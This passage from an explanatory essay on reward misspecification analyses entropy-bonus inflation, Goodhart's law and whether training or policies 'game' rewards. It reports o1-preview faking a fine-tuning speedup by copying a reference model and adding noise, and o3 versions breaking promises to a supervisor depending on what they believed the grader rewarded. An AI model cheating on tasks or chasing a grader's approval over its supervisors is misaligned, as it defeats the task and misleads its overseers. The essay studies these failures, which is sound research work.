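Blaming the designer has limits too. Amodei and colleagues argue that wrong objectives have common causes, so we can learn something general from them instead of treating each as one designer's mistake. One cause is that a system can only partly observe some goals. Another is Goodhart's law. For example, a designer might reward a cleaning robot for using bleach because bleach use normally tracks how much it cleans, and the robot might then pour bleach down the drain.

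Cases of entropy inflation also share a cause, which is that a weight suited to one task can be far too large for another. "The designer chose the wrong α" may be true of one run, but it doesn't explain why the same failure occurred in walking robots, grid worlds and language models.

### Training, policies and formulas

A person who games a rule usually knows what the rule is for. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a student who copies homework to get the right answers without learning the material. In machine learning, the subject of the verb "game" can be the training process, the policy or the formula, and each claim needs different evidence.

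Saying that *training* gamed the bonus means that it raised the stated sum without achieving what the designer wanted. The training code calculates the entropy and changes the network's parameters to increase it, which requires no information about the designer's purpose. Researchers can check the claim by comparing the sum with a separate measure of the goal.

In a typical language-model run, the policy network receives text and returns a probability for each possible next token. Its input doesn't include α, the entropy or the bonus, which the training code uses separately. Because the policy never observes the bonus, it can't discover it by experience and then try to increase it. Saying that the *policy* gamed the bonus is therefore misleading, because it suggests that the network chose its outputs for that purpose.

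The *formula* is open to gaming, roughly, if it is hackable as Skalse and colleagues define the term, and one can show this without training anything.

Verma wrote that the model "games the entropy bonus". This is reasonable shorthand for what training did if the sum of reward and entropy bonus really rose. But a claim about what the model was trying to do would need evidence other than Verma's entropy curves.

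*Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by Alex Turner, explains why a policy need not pursue the reward that shaped it. In Turner's account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, so "cognition-updater" would be a better name. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, this strengthens the robot's ability to recognize trash, pick it up and put it away. The robot's network need not represent the button or want anyone to press it.

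One objection is that training selects for policies that earn a lot of reward, so it should produce policies that seek reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that seek it. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for reaching the goal and reaching red objects.

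The case for saying that a policy seeks entropy is even weaker. Entropy is a property of the distribution a text is sampled from, not of the text itself. If a policy aimed to write a particular string of nonsense, it would give that string a high probability, and the policy's entropy would be low. Once a policy is completely uniform, it assigns the same probabilities after every prompt, so its output cannot depend on any belief about a bonus.

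Turner limits the essay to policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. Soft Q-learning instead derives the action probabilities from an estimate that includes future entropy, so it is more accurate there to say that the agent acts on predicted entropy. The agent still has no information about why the designer wanted entropy.

### Exploited rewards and gamed tasks

*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a 2026 essay, argues that the term covers two phenomena that need different remedies. In misspecified-reward exploitation, training reinforces a strategy that scores highly under the reward function but that the developers would have preferred not to reward. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task described to it in words.

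The essay classifies the boat and the Lego brick as misspecified-reward exploitation. Diagnosing this requires knowing the reward function used in training and what the developers wanted, as well as the behaviour. Task gaming, by contrast, is visible in the behaviour itself. For example, the evaluation organization METR asked the model o1-preview to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing what it did. After several failed attempts, the model made the script copy a reference model and add random noise to simulate the effect of fine-tuning.

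Being rewarded for unintended behaviour in training and cheating on tasks often occur together, as when a model is rewarded for passing faulty tests and learns to cheat on tests. But a model can learn flattery from a reward that favours it without cheating on any task, and it can cheat without having been rewarded for cheating. METR points out that models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations, and takes their cheating as evidence that they learned to cheat in training. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that this is only one possible explanation. A model might instead have learned persistence from well-designed rewards and then applied it to tasks it could not solve honestly.

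Entropy inflation counts as misspecified-reward exploitation when the noisy policy scores highly on R + αH. The definition refers to a reward function, so it covers an entropy reward directly. An entropy cost adds nothing to the return, so the definition covers it only if we read "reward function" as "stated objective".

Entropy inflation isn't task gaming. A model games a task by producing something that passes the test or looks like success, such as a program that returns the expected answers without calculating them. Entropy inflation produces random tokens, which fail almost any test a user could set and score well only on the entropy term in the training code. A remedy for cheating, such as making a model more likely to report that it can't complete a task, would therefore not reduce entropy inflation.

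*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes a different distinction, between reward gaming and reward tampering. In reward gaming, the reward function gives a high reward to undesired behaviour, and a better reward function would in principle solve the problem. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that determines its reward. Entropy inflation is reward gaming by this definition, because the code still calculates the bonus as the designer wrote it.

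### When a model does act on beliefs about reward

Some models may literally pursue reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. The paper tests for this by changing those beliefs and checking whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

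They fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one kind of behaviour while users or developers prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The preferences conflict because a model that learned only what the grader liked might assume that users liked it too. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how AI models behave, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.

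Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one experiment, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
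|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded, and it mostly kept its promise when it believed that was honesty. Its 87% rate was close to its rate before it saw any documents, so most of the difference came from the documents about honesty.

The researchers compared preferences about coding style across 14 evaluations to check whether later models were simply responding more strongly to any document. Later versions sided increasingly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other authorities against each other. The growing sensitivity was therefore mostly specific to the grader, although its strength varied between evaluations.

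In a separate experiment, training the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results cover particular versions of o3 in particular settings, mainly coding, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something that can vary with context. Their measure also doesn't distinguish a model that pursues a grader's approval for its own sake from one that pursues it for some further purpose. But it does show that a change in a model's belief about the reward caused a change in its behaviour, and most descriptions of gaming lack this kind of evidence.

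In a later essay published under the name TurnTrout, Turner withdraws one of the original arguments, that a system was unlikely to start seeking reward early in training because it would not yet know about reward. Language models already have the concept when reinforcement learning begins, so training can reinforce thoughts about it. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not by itself produce a system that reliably prefers a higher reward signal to a completed task and tries to influence the signal itself. The promise-breaking versions of o3 don't refute that prediction, because they broke their promises to finish the task.

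A similar experiment could give Verma's sentence a literal meaning. Researchers would use documents to teach one copy of the search agent that training rewards unpredictable wording, and another copy that training penalizes it. They would then measure both copies' entropy without any further training on a bonus. If the first copy's entropy were much higher, it would make sense to say that the model was trying to raise its entropy. If the copies did not differ, the evidence would favour saying only that training raised it.

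### Whether there is a true goal to miss

Whether we blame a proxy or a weight, we are comparing the stated objective with what the designer wanted, which may not have been definite. People do not have a utility function in their heads. To infer one from their behaviour, an observer has to decide which situations to consider, how to resolve contradictions and how to extend the result to new cases. Different choices lead to different goals, and none is obviously the true one.

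This hardly matters for the Lego brick, since any sensible account of the designers' wishes has the red brick on top of the blue one. It matters more for entropy, because few designers could say exactly how much they value it. But a range can be enough. Suppose that the designer values entropy at some weight w that is vague but certainly below 0.08. In the earlier single-token example, the policy that is always right is worth 1, while the best policy for the stated sum is worth

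0.127 + 10.80w.

This is less than 1 whenever w is below about 0.081. We can therefore conclude that the noisy policy is worse throughout the range without knowing the true value of w.

Other comparisons are more sensitive to the weight w. For example, the ranking of the noisy policy and the trained model reverses at a w of about 0.017. If the designer's preferences don't determine whether w is 0.01 or 0.03, they also leave open whether training made that model worse.

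Stuart Armstrong's essay *The reverse Goodhart problem* accepts that there is a true goal but asks why optimizing a proxy should harm it. Suppose that a proxy U and a goal V agree under familiar conditions, and that V falls behind as someone pushes U higher. One can then define another goal,

V′ = 2U − V,

which also agrees with U under familiar conditions but gets ahead of U by exactly as much as V falls behind. For someone with this second goal, optimizing the proxy works better than expected.

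The entropy bonus gives a simple example. Let U be the stated sum R + 0.1H, and let V be the reward R alone. Then V′ is R + 0.2H. All three agree on policies with almost no entropy. Moving from the always-right policy to the best policy for the stated sum has the following effects:

| Quantity | Always right | Best for the stated sum |
|---|---|---|
| Stated sum, R + 0.1H | 1.000 | 1.207 |
| Goal of reward alone, R | 1.000 | 0.127 |
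| Reverse goal, R + 0.2H | 1.000 | 2.287 |

A designer with the reverse goal would be pleased with the noise and might even think α was too low. We therefore need to know something about the designer's goal, as well as the formula and the trained policy, to tell whether a Goodhart problem occurred.

Several replies to Armstrong's essay object that V′ is an artificial goal because it has the proxy built into it. One reply restates Goodhart's law as a default. The fact that two quantities rise together under familiar conditions is not by itself a reason to expect the same under unfamiliar ones, which a powerful optimizer usually reaches. On this view, maximizing national income would eventually stop improving people's lives unless some special reason kept the two connected. Armstrong answers that expecting harm still relies on something about human values that needs explaining.

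Designers of reasoning models don't need to settle that general dispute. They want correct answers, and random tokens almost never form one, so they know that extreme entropy defeats their goal without relying on the default. It is also implausible that they secretly want R + 0.2H, since they treat the noisy run as a failure and lower the weight.

### A description in five parts

A description of such a failure is more useful if it states the formula, the intended goal, what training maximized, where that differs from the goal, and what fix follows. Writers can then postpone deciding whether to call it gaming. The table gives these details for the Lego brick, following Krakovna and colleagues, and for the single-token example of entropy inflation.

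| | Lego brick | Entropy inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm isn't touching it | R + 0.1H, with 152,064 tokens |
| Intended goal | The red brick on top of the blue one | The correct token, with enough variety during training to find it |
| What was maximized | The height, by turning the brick over | The sum, which is 1.207 for the best policy and 1 for an always-right one |
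| Where the two part | Turning the brick raises its bottom face without stacking it | Moving one percentage point of probability off the good token usually loses 0.01 of reward and gains about 0.012 from the bonus |
| Fix | Also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick | Lower α to 0.05, or count only plausible tokens, and check that training still finds the correct one |

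The third row is harder to fill in than the familiar retellings suggest. Popov and colleagues first reported the flipped brick in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017). They say they calculated the arm's grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. In the reward scheme they list, the arm earned 0.25 at each step for lifting the first brick at least 3 cm off the table, and 1 at each step for stacking it. They wanted the smaller reward to guide the arm towards the larger one.

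The paper does not give the reward weights in use when the arm flipped the brick. If they were the ones listed, and a flipped brick earned 0.25 per step, the arm could have collected at most 37.5 in a test episode of 150 steps. Stacking the bricks within the first 50 steps and leaving them there would have earned at least 100. In that case, flipping did not maximize the stated objective, and the behavior should be described as the result of training that stopped at an easy partial reward.

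The same paper reports an arm that held the brick but would not stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. A designer could correct the rewards, but Popov and colleagues also found a way to do without the intermediate ones. They started some training episodes partway through a successful attempt, so that the arm often came close to finishing. A reward for the completed stack was then enough, although it had taught the arm nothing when every episode began with both bricks on the table. Designers who use an entropy bonus can similarly try to improve it, or remove it and make useful actions easier to find in some other way.

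It helps if one can measure the gap between the formula and the goal. Osei does this for the cleaning robot that hid dirt under a rug. Each piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has either reached the bin or not, so

sensor reward = dirt delivered + dirt hidden or never delivered.

The robot trained on the sensor alone gained a total sensor reward of 2 over an episode, all of it from hidden dirt. Osei then trained a robot with a penalty for hiding dirt or failing to deliver it. That robot gained a total sensor reward of 3 and delivered 2 of the 4 pieces. It also learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning and trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the penalty.

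For a designer who wants only reward, an entropy-regularized objective differs from the intended one by the entropy bonus, αH. In the single-token example, the bonus makes up 1.080 of the noisy policy's score of 1.207. Recording the reward and the bonus separately would reveal the problem during training, in line with the advice in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* to log real task metrics apart from the training reward. A designer who also wants exploration would need a separate measure of it, such as pass@k.

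If the noisy policy scores lower on the stated sum of reward and entropy bonus than an earlier checkpoint did, the entry for what was maximized should be "nothing". The description should then attribute the failure to how the bonus affected training, not to which policy would maximize the sum.
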